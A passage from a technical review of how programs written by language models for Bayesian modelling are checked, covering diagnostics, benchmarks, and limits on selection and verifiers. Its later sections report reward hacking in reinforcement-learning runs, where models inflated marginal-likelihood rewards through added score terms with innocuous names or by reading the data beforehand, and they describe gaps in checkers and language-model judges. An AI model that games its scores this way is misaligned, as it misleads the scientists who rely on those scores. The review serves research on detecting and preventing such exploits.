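where *W* is the average variance within a chain and *V* estimates the variance over all chains together. If the chains agree, R̂ is close to 1. Take two long chains that each have a standard deviation of 1, one centred on 0 and the other on 2. In the basic version of the formula, *W* is 1, and *V* adds the variance of the two centres, which is 2. R̂ is then √3, or about 1.73. Xu and colleagues require a value below 1.05.

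They also count *divergences* and allow up to 15. Many engines move through the posterior by simulating, in small steps, a ball rolling over a surface. A divergence is a step where this simulation breaks down, usually because the surface curves too sharply. A related measure, the effective sample size, estimates how many independent draws would give as much information as the chains do.

These diagnostics all check the computation rather than the model's fit to the data, so a straight line fitted to a curve can still have perfect diagnostic values. They can also miss a failed computation, because chains that all fail to reach the same region will give similar results.

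### Held-out predictive density

For *n* observations that the program was not fitted on, and *S* posterior draws, the held-out predictive density is

(1/*n*) × Σᵢ log[(1/*S*) × Σₛ *p*(*y*ᵢ | θₛ)].

On average over enough new data, no program can beat the true process on this score. The score penalises predictions that are off target or have the wrong spread. Like a marginal likelihood, it means little on its own, so Xu and colleagues compare each program's score with that of a correct program and reject the program if its score is more than 0.15 nats per observation lower.

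That tolerance is fairly loose. The 60% and 80% coin programs would both pass, because they score 0.022 and 0.028 nats per flip below the real coin, but both fail the check on the number of heads.

A test-set score also becomes less reliable when it is used repeatedly to choose between programs. *AutoStan* (Dürr, 2026) let an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 revise Stan programs and keep the changes that improved the score on a hidden test set. On one simulated dataset, the agent replaced straight lines with bent ones and the score improved, although the true lines were straight. The test set had only 75 observations, and the agent had already scored ten programs on it.

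### What the checks caught

Xu and colleagues' benchmark has 200 cases covering 14 types of error in ten model families, including regression, count, survival and time-series models. Each case pairs simulated data with a correct program and a faulty one. The table shows how many faulty programs and how many correct programs each set of checks rejected.

| Checks | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
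| Unit tests | 0% | 0% |
| Simulation-based calibration alone | 5% | 5% |
| Sampler diagnostics alone | 6% | 2% |
| Posterior predictive checks alone | 56% | 0% |
| Held-out density alone, compared with the correct program | 59% | 2% or less |
| Predictive checks, sampler diagnostics and simulation-based calibration | 62% | 2% |
| The same, plus a comparison with a simple regression | 68% | 2% |
| The same, plus a search over standard models | 78% | 2% |
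| Predictive checks, sampler diagnostics and held-out density compared with the correct program | 88% | 2% |

Unit tests score zero because the researchers chose faulty programs that pass them. The tests require only that a program compiles, runs and returns finite numbers in the right format. A programmer could write a stricter test, but it would need a statistical check like those in the other rows.

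Simulation-based calibration raised at least as many false alarms as it caught errors. Adding it to the predictive checks and sampler diagnostics left the total caught at 62%. Predictive checks and held-out density each caught many errors that the other missed, so combining them worked much better than using either alone.

The 88% is an upper bound because it requires the correct program, and somebody who had that would not need to check another one. Without the correct program, the range is 62% to 78%. The 78% comes from automatically fitting a small library of standard models and rejecting any program that predicts clearly worse than the best of them. Most errors in the benchmark are departures from a standard model, so the library is likely to contain a model close to the correct one. The library would probably help less with an unusual scientific problem.

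Even when statistical checks rarely reject correct programs, there is real doubt about whether a program that passes is correct. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 programs that run, and 250 of them are misspecified. Checks that catch 62% of the misspecified programs reject 155 and pass 95. If the checks also wrongly reject 2% of the 750 correct programs, they pass the other 735. About 11% of the programs that pass are therefore misspecified, compared with 25% before the checks.

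The pattern of failures also partly indicates the cause. For example, too many zeros suggest a different kind of fault than disagreeing chains do. A simple set of rules based on such patterns identified the right type of error for 61% of the detected faults and ranked it in the top two for 77%. The most common confusion was among three errors that all make the predictions too narrow.

### Programs written from scratch

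Errors that researchers plant may differ from the ones language models make, so Xu and colleagues also had nine language models write programs from neutral descriptions of nine kinds of task, with 45 programs planned per model. Depending on the model, 74% to 100% of the programs ran, and 15% to 47% of those were misspecified. The common faults were the wrong distribution for the data, too little allowance for variation in counts, and forms that the sampler could not explore.

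The researchers then asked each language model to repair its misspecified programs, with up to three revisions. The feedback was one of the following, among others:

- no feedback, only a statement that the model may be misspecified and a request for a corrected version
- the result of the unit tests
- a review by another language model, which received the program and a summary of the data
- the diagnostics, with a plain-language reading such as that the spread of the data lies in the extreme tail of the predictions

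The last four columns of the table give the share of misspecified programs that each language model repaired.

| Language model | Ran | Misspecified, of those that ran | No feedback | Unit tests | Language-model judge | Diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 47% | 41% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89% | 35% | 36% | 0% | 64% | 93% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 34% | 54% | 46% | 46% | 92% |
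| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 15% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 86% | 27% | 50% | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 79% | 27% | 44% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 74% | 18% | 33% | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 88% | 17% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% | 71% | 71% |
| Seven stronger models, pooled | | | 46% | 36% | 71% | 84% |

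Diagnostics did best overall. Their lead over no feedback is large and statistically solid (*p* ≈ 10⁻⁸), but their lead over the language-model judge is less certain (*p* = 0.029). A generic checklist of good statistical practice, at 63%, fell between no feedback and the judge.

The results for single models are too noisy to rank them. About 40 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's programs ran and about six were misspecified, so one program changes its repair rate by about 17 percentage points. Gemini-3.1-pro did better with no feedback than with diagnostics, also on a handful of programs. The pooled 36% for unit tests looks too high for the rows above it, since the simple average for the eight models other than GPT-4o-mini is 21%, but a lower figure would widen the gap.

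The comparison overstates the diagnostics' usefulness in one respect. Xu and colleagues define the verdict that ends the repair loop to include a check against the correct program. A user without that program would have a weaker signal for when to stop.

### The harm done by a passing test

Unit-test feedback did worse than no feedback, and a separate, larger experiment with planted errors found the same thing. It tested fifteen language models on four errors that nobody could find by reading the code without the data, such as assuming normally distributed noise for data with extreme values. Over 228 matched attempts, the models fixed 46% of the programs with diagnostics, 36% with no feedback and 27% with unit-test feedback. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 75% of its programs with no feedback and 25% after passing unit tests. Diagnostics raised GPT-5.1's rate from 33% to 92%.

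Xu and colleagues attribute the harm to false confidence. A message that all checks pass gives the language model a reason to leave the program alone, even though the tests don't check its statistics. The prompts' wording probably contributes to the difference, because the "no feedback" prompt suggests that something may be wrong. The experiment therefore compares a vague warning with false reassurance, and does not show how a language model would behave with no message at all.

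Unit-test feedback did not harm every model. Gemini-2.5-flash and Gemini-2.5-pro fixed more planted errors with it than with no feedback. Diagnostics did little for the weakest models, which could not use a correct diagnosis to improve the program, or for models that already fixed most errors without them. GPT-5.5, the newest OpenAI model in the test (April 2026), fixed 83% of errors with or without diagnostics. Newer models may need diagnostics less for textbook errors like these, though each model's rate is based on only 12 to 24 attempts.

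### Features nobody chose to test

A predictive check covers only the statistics that someone selected, as the benchmark's weakest result illustrates. Programs for yes-or-no outcomes usually convert a weighted sum of the inputs, η, into a probability with the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e^(−η)). Some of the faulty programs instead used η itself as the probability, cutting it off at 0 and 1. The full set of checks, with the correct program for comparison, caught this error only 26% of the time.

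An S-shaped curve is nearly straight in the middle of its range. At η = −1, 0 and 1 it gives 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73, and the line 0.5 + 0.23η gives the same values to two decimals. But at η = 4 the curve gives 0.98, while the line has passed 1 and so predicts certainty.

Checking more statistics does not necessarily help. For yes-or-no data, the share of yes answers determines all four main statistics (the mean, the standard deviation, the number of zeros and the maximum), and fitting the program already brings its predicted share close to the observed one. A better check would group the cases by predicted probability and see whether, for example, 90% of those with a prediction of 0.9 turned out to be yes.

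Changing volatility was the other case where the checks did poorly, at 56%. A program that assumes constant variance can get the overall spread right even if the real data alternate between calm and turbulent periods.

### Predictions wide enough to cover the error

A program can also pass because its predictions are too vague for the checks to reject. Suppose pupils' test scores have a standard deviation of 4 within each school and the schools' averages have a standard deviation of 3, so the overall standard deviation is 5. A program that ignores schools estimates a standard deviation of 5. Its simulated scores have the right mean, spread and maximum, so it passes all the standard checks.

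A check on the school averages would reject the program, but somebody has to think of grouping the scores by school first. With 25 pupils per school, the program predicts that the averages will vary by about 5/√25 = 1, but they actually vary by about 3.1.

Held-out density would catch this error too, since the program loses about log(5/4) = 0.22 nats per pupil against one given the schools' averages. If the averages varied by only 2, though, the loss would be 0.11 nats, within the tolerance of 0.15. In the benchmark, Xu and colleagues caught programs with missing group structure 80% of the time, and they attribute the misses to excess predictive spread.

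### Same predictions, different causes

Predictive checks cannot detect some modelling errors, even with well-chosen statistics. Xu and colleagues note that programs with different causal structures can make the same predictions. This can happen with only two variables.

Suppose a survey records how much people exercise and how good their mood is, both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation is 0.8. Three programs could describe the survey:

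| Program | How it generates the data | Average mood if a trial sets everyone's exercise to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise improves mood | Draw exercise from a standard bell curve, then set mood = 0.8 × exercise + noise with variance 0.36 | 1.6 |
| Good mood leads to exercise | Draw mood from a standard bell curve, then set exercise = 0.8 × mood + noise with variance 0.36 | 0 |
| Health affects both | Draw health from a standard bell curve, then set each variable to 0.894 × health + its own noise with variance 0.2 | 0 |

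Each program produces the same joint distribution of exercise and mood, a two-dimensional bell curve with a correlation of 0.8, so any given set of survey responses has the same probability under each program. Their predictive checks, held-out densities and marginal likelihoods are therefore identical, and even after a million responses their posterior weights equal their prior weights. If the coefficients were unknown, different priors on them could make the marginal likelihoods differ, but for reasons unrelated to causation.

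The three programs make different predictions about interventions. Setting exercise to 2 changes mood only in the program that computes mood from exercise. A single trial participant with an exercise level of 2 and a mood of 1.6 would favour that program over either of the others by about 6 to 1. Setting people's mood instead, if that were possible, would distinguish the other two.

The two causal directions fit the data exactly equally well when relationships are linear and the noise is Gaussian, but curved relationships or other kinds of noise can make the direction detectable. An unobserved common cause is harder to rule out, because a sufficiently flexible one can reproduce any joint distribution. A discovery system can avoid much of this problem by setting its own experimental conditions, which is not possible when it works from existing data.

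### When the sampler fails

The opposite mistake is to reject a good model because the inference engine could not fit it. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a predictive check can fail because the model is wrong or because the inference was inaccurate, and the check does not distinguish the two.

One error in the benchmark is of this kind. In a model of related groups, the program can draw each group's value directly from a distribution with spread τ, or draw a value from a standard distribution and multiply it by τ. The two versions define the same model, but when τ is close to zero, the posterior in the direct version has a narrow funnel that the sampler cannot enter. Xu and colleagues report an R̂ of 1.15 and 104 divergences for the direct version and count it as a misspecification, although the problem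 is only in the computation.

*Mixture models*, which assume that the data come from two or more overlapping groups, cause similar trouble. In one of Dürr's experiments, about 6% of the observations were extreme outliers. The agent wrote a suitable program with one component for ordinary points and another for outliers. But the program didn't specify which component was which, so they swapped roles between chains. R̂ rose to 1.52 and the held-out score worsened. Once the agent fixed the spread of the outlier component at 10, the same structure produced the best score of the run. An automatic rule that discards any program with poor diagnostics could have rejected this structure before the agent corrected it.

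Xu and colleagues left mixtures and small neural networks out of their main figures because the sampler failed even on the correct programs. They acknowledge that this makes their 2% false-alarm rate a lower bound.

Bad inference can have several sources when a language model writes both the statistical model and its sampler. In *AI4BayesCode*, Zou, Jiang and Chen (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write five samplers for each of 16 models. With their checks switched off during writing, only 28 of the 80 samplers later passed all of them. With the checks on, the system could revise its code after a failure, and all 80 passed. Nearly all of these gave almost the same posterior as trusted software, but Zou and colleagues warn that silent errors may survive. They add that poor diagnostics can mean either a coding error or a model whose parameters cannot be determined from the data, and that telling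 these apart automatically is an open problem.

Simulation-based calibration helps separate computational errors from modelling errors. If inference also fails on data simulated from the program, the cause lies in the computation or the code. If inference works on the simulated data but the program fails a predictive check on the real data, the model is the most likely cause. The method has to refit the program many times, which limits its use. Xu and colleagues could run it only for small models.

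### Using diagnostics to guide the writing

RefineStat, from Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic (2025), in *RefineStat*, builds diagnostics into the process of writing a program. It uses small open language models with up to eight billion parameters. As the language model writes, the system checks each statement and has it rewritten if, for instance, it names a distribution that does not exist or gives one an invalid parameter. The engine then fits the finished program and runs seven checks:

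- R̂ is at most 1.05.
- Two effective sample sizes, for the centre and the tails of the posterior, are large enough.
- There are no divergences.
- A measure of how freely the sampler moves is high enough.
- The leave-one-out estimates are reliable for at least 80% of the observations.
- The leave-one-out score is a finite number.

A program must pass at least five of the seven checks. If it fails, the language model rewrites the likelihood up to twice, then the prior. RefineStat collects up to four acceptable programs and returns the one with the best leave-one-out score, which is the held-out log density summed over all observations.

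The checks during writing raised the share of runnable programs from about 10% to 45–50%. The next table compares RefineStat's scores with those of expert programs and OpenAI's o3, a much larger model from 2025. Higher scores are better.

| Dataset | Expert | RefineStat with a 7-billion-parameter model | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching in eight schools | −30.7 | −30.7 | −30.7 |
| Growth of dugongs (sea cows) | 22.4 | 8.4 | 22.8 |
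| Falcon counts | −112.6 | −114.3 | −133.3 |
| Deaths after heart surgery | −39.7 | −46.5 | −38.7 |
| Simulated counts from a smooth curve | −26.5 | −23.4 | −35.0 |

Using a small language model, RefineStat came close to the expert program or beat it on three of the five datasets. It fell well short on the other two, although Kanda and colleagues report that it passed all seven diagnostic checks on both. They describe its dugong score as slightly lower than the expert's, but the gap is 14 nats over 27 animals, or about 0.5 nats per animal, more than three times the tolerance that Xu and colleagues allow. RefineStat's score of 8.4 is about what a straight line gets on these data, although dugongs grow quickly when young and then level off. On the falcon counts, RefineStat with a different small model also passed all seven checks but scored 60 nats below the expert.

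These results are possible because the seven checks mainly test whether the computation is trustworthy. RefineStat runs no posterior predictive checks, a limitation Kanda and colleagues list. A plot of the dugongs' lengths against the fitted line would probably have shown the problem.

A program needs to pass only five of the seven checks, so the rule can also accept failed computations. On the eight-schools data, the program that matched the expert passed only five checks and had about 100 divergences. The diagnostics are still useful for identifying unreliable scores. On the simulated counts, a small Llama model without RefineStat got the best score of any small model, −21.6, but R̂ was 4.13, so the chains had not converged and the score meant little.

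A more serious problem appears in Kanda and colleagues' example of how refinement can change a program's structure. The original program predicts the falcon count *C* from the year, but a revised version predicts *C* from a formula that includes *C* itself. Leaving observations out does not reveal the error, because each missing count is still among the inputs and the formula can reproduce it exactly. Another revision predicts a different column of the data, so its score can't be compared with the others. Both revisions are valid code, and none of the seven checks tests whether a program still answers the original question.

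Stronger language models may need less of this help. *LLM-based Efficient Exploration for Probabilistic Program Synthesis with RefineStat* (Kanda, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote programs for the same benchmarks in a single attempt, without diagnostics, and that all of them scored close to the expert programs. But the benchmarks are well-known teaching datasets with published models, so this result may partly reflect recall of those models.

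## What happens when the language model is optimised against the score?

A system can optimise against its score without training, by generating many candidates and keeping the one that scores best. That candidate's score tends to be too high. Training optimises further by making the language model more likely to write whatever scored well before, including programs whose scores are wrong.

### The best of many noisy scores

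Suppose 1,000 programs are equally good, and the verifier scores each one with a random error that has a standard deviation of one nat. On average, the highest score is about 3.2 nats too high, which makes the winner look about 25 times as probable as it should. Such errors arise when an engine estimates a marginal likelihood from a limited number of draws, or when a held-out score is computed from only a few observations.

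McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, use a simple approximation for the expected best of *K* equally good candidates:

expected best score ≈ σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(2*K*)).

σ is the standard deviation of the errors, and Φ⁻¹ gives the point on a standard bell curve that has a given share of the area below it. For 1,000 candidates the formula gives 3.29, slightly above the exact 3.24. The inflation grows slowly, from about 1.5 nats with 10 candidates to 2.5 with 100 and 4.9 with a million. The formula assumes independent errors, so the inflation would be smaller if the language model wrote nearly the same program forty times.

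A model with an inflated score can still be a good choice. McLatchie and Vehtari simulated 100 observations and compared up to 100 regressions, only one of which used a relevant variable. With 100 candidates, the highest score was clearly too high unless that variable had a fairly strong effect. But the regression with that score still predicted new data about as well as the best one available, so the harm comes from treating the score as a measure of how well it predicts.

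If the candidates really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the expected overstatement as

*e*²/(*s*² + *e*²) × √(*s*² + *e*²) × κ,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the true differences, *e* is that of the independent errors, and κ is the expected best of *K* draws from a standard bell curve. If *s* and *e* are both one nat and there are 1,000 candidates, the winner appears to be 4.6 nats better than the average candidate, and half of that lead is error.

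Hu and Tang then studied loops that reuse the same test items. Small Qwen language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions. Each round produced four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. With 16 test items, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 test items, it was 1 to 5 points higher. When a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started with an instruction that already worked well, the score rose by an average of 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks across four runs with 16 items. Held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one task and did not change on the other.

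Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not improve the final results. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used removed the average bias, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. These experiments involved instructions, but the same problem affects a loop that revises probabilistic programs against one small test set, as Dürr's AutoStan does.

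### When wrong answers can pass

Many verifiers accept or reject each candidate instead of ranking them, so a common strategy is to keep sampling until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed why this stops helping in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had language models write short programs, used a benchmark's ordinary unit tests as the verifier, and checked the programs that passed with a much larger set of tests. Programs that passed the unit tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. Even with unlimited attempts, some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

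More attempts could also do harm. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went to hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. If the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, even if computing was free.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, turned this limit into an exact formula. Let *p* be the probability that a sample is correct, τ the probability that the verifier accepts a correct answer, and *f* the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If the system picks at random among the accepted answers from *N* samples, then

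P(correct answer) = (τ*p*/*a*) × (1 − (1 − *a*)^*N*), with *a* = τ*p* + *f*(1 − *p*).

The second factor approaches 1 as *N* grows, so the first factor is a ceiling. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. The ceiling is 71% on a problem where 20% of the samples are correct, but only 17% where 2% are correct.

Iyengar also found that stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch. On one programming benchmark, 31% of GPT-4o's wrong answers passed the tests, compared with 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's. This is consistent with the findings of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If GPT-4o were right 90% of the time and Vicuna-7B were right 10% of the time, about 3% of GPT-4o's accepted answers would be wrong, compared with about 12% of Vicuna-7B's.

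Even a small rate of verifier errors can greatly reduce accuracy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment with 512 school maths questions and 32 sampled answers to each. About 21% of the individual answers were correct. Choosing answers with a perfect verifier gave 77% accuracy, but flipping 10% of its verdicts at random reduced this to 53%, and flipping 30% reduced it to 29%. A verifier that checked only the format of the answer did no better than choosing at random.

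Systems that rank probabilistic programs usually favour the highest score, and Iyengar derives a different limit for these systems. As the number of samples grows, accuracy approaches the share of correct answers at the very top of the score range. A verifier that is accurate on average can therefore still fail if a rare kind of wrong answer gets the highest scores.

### Scores that are not probabilities

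Probabilistic programs allow exactly this kind of wrong answer. Write *Z*(*y*) for the marginal likelihood that a program reports when the data are *y*. Karwowski and colleagues say that a program exhibits likelihood hacking if, for at least one setting of its inputs,

Σ *Z*(*y*) ≠ 1,

where the sum runs over every dataset that could have occurred. For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum.

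The uniform-prior coin program gives heads, heads, tails a probability of 1/12. Adding one line that raises the log score by 5 nats multiplies this by *e*⁵, or about 148, so the program returns 12.4, which is not a valid probability. The values for the eight possible three-flip sequences now sum to 148 instead of 1. If the fair coin is the only other candidate and both start with equal weight, the program's posterior weight rises from 0.40 to 0.99.

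The extra line raises the score of every value of the bias equally, so the posterior for the bias and the program's predictions stay the same. Posterior predictive checks, simulation-based calibration, sampler diagnostics and held-out predictive density would give the same results as before, because none depends on a constant added to the score.

Breaking the rule lowers some programs' scores. If the coin program observes each flip twice, its score for heads, heads, tails falls from 1/12 to 1/105, and the scores of all eight sequences add up to only 0.34. Probabilities of discrete outcomes are at most 1, so squaring them never makes them larger. Continuous measurements have probability *densities*, which can exceed 1. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of about 4 at its centre, and counting a measurement there twice raises this to about 16.

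### Training on three coin flips

Karwowski and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model from 2025, to write PyMC programs for three coin flips. They used reinforcement learning, in which the language model becomes more likely to produce outputs like the ones that earned high rewards. Each step went as follows:

1. The researchers generated five sets of three flips, each from a coin with a random bias.
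2. The language model wrote 160 programs for each set.
3. The engine estimated each program's log marginal likelihood for the flips, and this was the reward.
4. Training made programs with above-average rewards for their set more likely. Programs that did not run had no effect.

An honest program cannot receive a reward above zero, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. The fair coin, for instance, receives −2.1. Because there were only eight possible sequences, the researchers could also add up a program's probabilities directly. They did this for five to ten programs every five steps, with a small tolerance for estimation error.

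| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps completed | 29 | 28 |
| Programs that ran | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Programs with an added score term | 804 (4.6%) | 606 (3.6%) |
| Programs with a reward above zero | 64 | 42 |
| Programs at the reward cap of +20 | 5 | 12 |

By step 5 of each run, the check had found a program, out of eight tested, whose probabilities did not sum to one. The most extreme rewards were between +7 and +20 nats. Every program with a reward above +3 nats used `pm.Potential`, a PyMC function that adds any quantity to the log score. Statisticians also use it legitimately, for example to express expert knowledge that no standard distribution captures.

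Some of the added terms had ordinary-sounding names, such as "regularisation", "smoothness" or "bias_prior". Regularisation normally penalises extreme values to keep a model from overfitting. One term with this name added at least 6.9 nats for every possible bias, 23 nats at a bias of 0.4 or 0.6, and up to 138 nats at exactly 0.5. Such names make the programs harder to audit, but they are not evidence of an intention to deceive, since ordinary code often uses similar names for similar terms.

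One of the printed programs used no added term. It read the flips first and calculated the coin's probability of heads from them, so each flip was in effect certain to come out as it had. Such a program gives each of the eight sequences a probability of 1, for a total of 8. Its reward is zero, which is higher than any ordinary coin program's but still a possible value, so a check for positive rewards would miss it.

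### How much did training contribute?

Training may have contributed less than these results suggest. Some of the highest rewards came from the first steps of the runs, when the language model had hardly changed. Karwowski and colleagues list one program that earned +7.6 at step 0 and another that reached the cap at step 1. The instructions also listed `pm.Potential` as a permitted function.

For comparison, the researchers sampled 1,400 programs from seven untrained language models, and an automatic classifier flagged 0.8% of the programs as exploits. None of the seven models was Qwen3-4B, so the choice of language model could partly explain the difference between this rate and the roughly 4% of programs with added terms.

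A second experiment gives little sign that training made such exploits more common. The researchers trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, for 200 steps to write Stan programs for straight-line relationships. One program earned a reward of 1,842, when the average was −2.9. It added the squared gaps between the line and the data to the score, so the score rose as the fit got worse. Such programs kept appearing, but the language model did not learn to write them consistently, and the estimated rise in their frequency was not clearly different from zero. It instead settled on a few correct programs, and by the end only about 5% of its programs were distinct. The researchers capped rewards at 50 in this experiment, which reduced the advantage of the most extreme exploits.

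The prompts may also have supplied some of the ideas for exploits. One example program in the regression prompts scored the same data twice, and a later exploit had almost the same form.

The risk exists even without training, because selecting programs by score can favour exploits even when they are rare. In the coin runs, about two programs per step earned an impossible reward, so a system that kept the highest-scoring program from each step would usually have kept one of them. Domke drew 1,024 programs for most problems. At the untrained models' rate of 0.8%, a sample of that size would contain about eight exploits. Not all of them would raise the score, but a single large bonus is enough to give one program nearly all the posterior weight.

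### A language in which scores must be probabilities

Karwowski and colleagues designed a small probabilistic language that excludes these programs. It has three conditions:

- **Use each data point once.** A program must observe each data point exactly once and cannot read it beforehand. Afterwards, the program may use the value freely.
- **Add nothing else to the score.** Only observations can change it.
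- **Observe data only under proper distributions.** The probabilities in each distribution must sum to one, so a program cannot add two distributions together without averaging them.

A single flip shows what each condition prevents:

| What the program does | Score for heads | Score for tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observes the flip once, with a bias of 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Observes the flip twice | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
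| Reads the flip and sets the bias to match | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Adds 5 nats to the score | 89.0 | 59.4 | 148.4 |
| Adds the coin's distribution to itself | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 |

The proof that the conditions are sufficient works by adding up one data point at a time. For any fixed bias, the program's score for three flips is the product

*q*(first) × *q*(second | first) × *q*(third | first, second).

The probabilities for the third flip sum to 1 whatever the first two flips were, so summing over the third flip leaves the probability of the first two. Summing over the second flip and then the first leaves 1. This is true for every bias, and the prior is a proper distribution, so the average over biases is also 1. Karwowski and colleagues extend the argument to every program in the language by showing that each basic operation, and each way of combining operations, preserves the total.

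The result makes a high score indicate a good model again. For a normalised program (one whose probabilities sum to one), the average log score on new data equals a constant minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true process. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, no normalised program can average more than −0.611 nats per new flip, and only a program that predicts 70% reaches that figure. This limit does not apply to a program that can add 5 nats to its score.

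Checking directly that a program's probabilities over all possible datasets sum to one would be simpler than a new language, but it rarely works outside toy problems. Domke's 22-day rain record is one of about 4.2 million possible records, and the engine would have to score the program on each one. Looking for impossible scores doesn't work for continuous data either, because legitimate log densities can be positive. The expert program for the dugong data scored +22.4.

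### Checkers for PyMC and Stan

Two tools apply these ideas to languages people already use. One of them, SafePyMC, inspects a PyMC model before inference and rejects it if it has an added score term, uses a custom density, or doesn't connect its observations to the supplied data. In a test set, SafePyMC rejected all 20 exploits and accepted the one legitimate program.

That test was easy because the researchers chose the exploits from the highest-scoring programs, which relied on `pm.Potential`. A search for that name would probably have worked as well. Testing a single honest program also gives almost no information about false alarms. The program that read the flips in advance contains no added term or custom density, and it observes the supplied data, so SafePyMC's three rules would apparently accept it. PyMC programs are written in Python, which allows code to alter a model while it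 runs, and the researchers acknowledge that no such checker can be complete.

SafeStan applies a stricter check to the text of a Stan program, requiring each data variable to appear in exactly one observation before any other use. This would exclude a program that reads the flips before observing them. Stronger guarantees are possible in Stan because its syntax is more restricted than Python's.

Karwowski and colleagues also tried two gates during training, each in a run of 12 steps:

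- **The SafeStan gate** translated PyMC programs into Stan and checked them. It penalised 8 of the 4,550 programs that ran. Five of these merely mentioned `pm.Potential` in a comment, and three broke a rule. The gate used a lightweight version of the checker.
- **The judge gate** asked another language model, GPT-5.2, whether each program was honest. It labelled 5 of 9,203 programs as likelihood hacking. Three received a penalty, and the other two kept their rewards because the judge's confidence was below 0.8.

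These penalties are too few to show that either gate stopped the language model from learning to hack. Added score terms had appeared in about 4% of programs in the main runs, so either the gates reduced them very quickly or the model wrote few of them from the start.

A separate check of sampled programs is somewhat more informative. Adding up the probabilities exposed 11 exploits among 961 programs from runs without a gate and none among 638 from runs with one. But only 218 of the 638 came from runs with the SafeStan gate. If that gate had no effect, a sample of 218 would still contain no exploits about 8% of the time.

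Karwowski and colleagues have accordingly softened their claims about SafeStan. In March 2026, they wrote that it "prevents" likelihood hacking under optimisation pressure. In the August version they wrote "suppresses", and in the current one they say only that the checkers rejected every family of exploits found.

### What the restrictions cost

A safe language is useful only if scientists can write their models in it. Karwowski and colleagues collected 1,163 Stan models from textbooks, tutorials and other public sources, and had a language model try to translate each one into SafeStan. Of these, 315 needed no change and 406 needed only mechanical changes, such as reordering lines. Together, these make up 62% of the collection, though the share ranged from 49% to 88% depending on the source. The researchers ran the originals and translations to confirm that the results matched.

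The most common obstacle, in 164 models, was an *improper prior*, which spreads probability evenly over an infinite range and so cannot sum to one. Another 40 models needed a built-in way to write mixtures, which SafeStan could add. Fixing both problems is projected to raise the share of models that fit to 79.5%. Of the other 238 models that did not fit, 109 use specialised likelihoods, such as those for survival studies in which some patients are still alive at the end.

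A system that ranks programs by marginal likelihood loses little by excluding improper priors, because a model with such a prior has no valid marginal likelihood. The proposed replacement is a very wide proper prior, but this can lower a program's score while barely changing its predictions, so the system could rank a good model below a worse one.

### What a normalised program can still get wrong

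A program can satisfy all three conditions and still get a score it doesn't deserve. If the language model sees the flips heads, heads, tails before it writes the program, it can give that sequence a probability of 1 and every other sequence a probability of 0. These probabilities sum to 1, and no program whose probabilities sum to 1 can score higher. The formal version of the experiment prevents this by scoring programs on data the language model has not seen, but the coin runs scored them on the same flips they were written to explain.

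The engine can also report the wrong number for a correct program. The proof concerns exact marginal likelihoods, but the coin experiment estimated them with 500 particles. A search for high scores will favour programs whose estimates happen to be too high. If the errors have a standard deviation of three nats, the top-ranked of 1,000 equally good programs gets a score 9.7 nats too high. Training could then reward a language model for writing programs that are hard to score accurately. Karwowski and colleagues leave exploits of approximate inference to future work, along with numerical failures such as overflow.

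Stan drops constants, which may have inflated some of Domke's scores and can also distort the scores of properly normalised programs. The researchers had to turn this behaviour off for the regression experiment.

Normalisation also doesn't test whether a model describes the world accurately. The two false coin programs, with biases of 60% and 80%, both satisfy every condition, and so does a program that treats the days of a rain record as independent. SafeStan stops a program from winning by adding a bonus to its score, but a false program can still win if every other candidate is worse.

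## What if a language model also supplies part of the check?

The judge gate that Karwowski and colleagues tried was itself a language model, as was the reviewer that guided some of the repairs in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Other systems have a language model compute the likelihood, fill in a graphical model, set the priors or choose the tests. The check then loses some of its independence, and a simple calculation shows how much less reliable this can make it.

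Suppose the proposer is wrong 20% of the time and the verifier passes 10% of wrong answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, accepted errors make up 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of outputs. Now suppose that in half of the wrong cases the verifier shares the proposer's mistake and always accepts it, while in the other half it still passes 10%. Accepted errors rise to

0.2 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 11%.

If the verifier also accepts every correct answer, about one accepted output in eight is wrong, compared with one in 41 before. Testing the verifier on wrong answers from another source could still give a pass rate of 10%, so the test would not reveal the problem.

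### When a language model computes the likelihood

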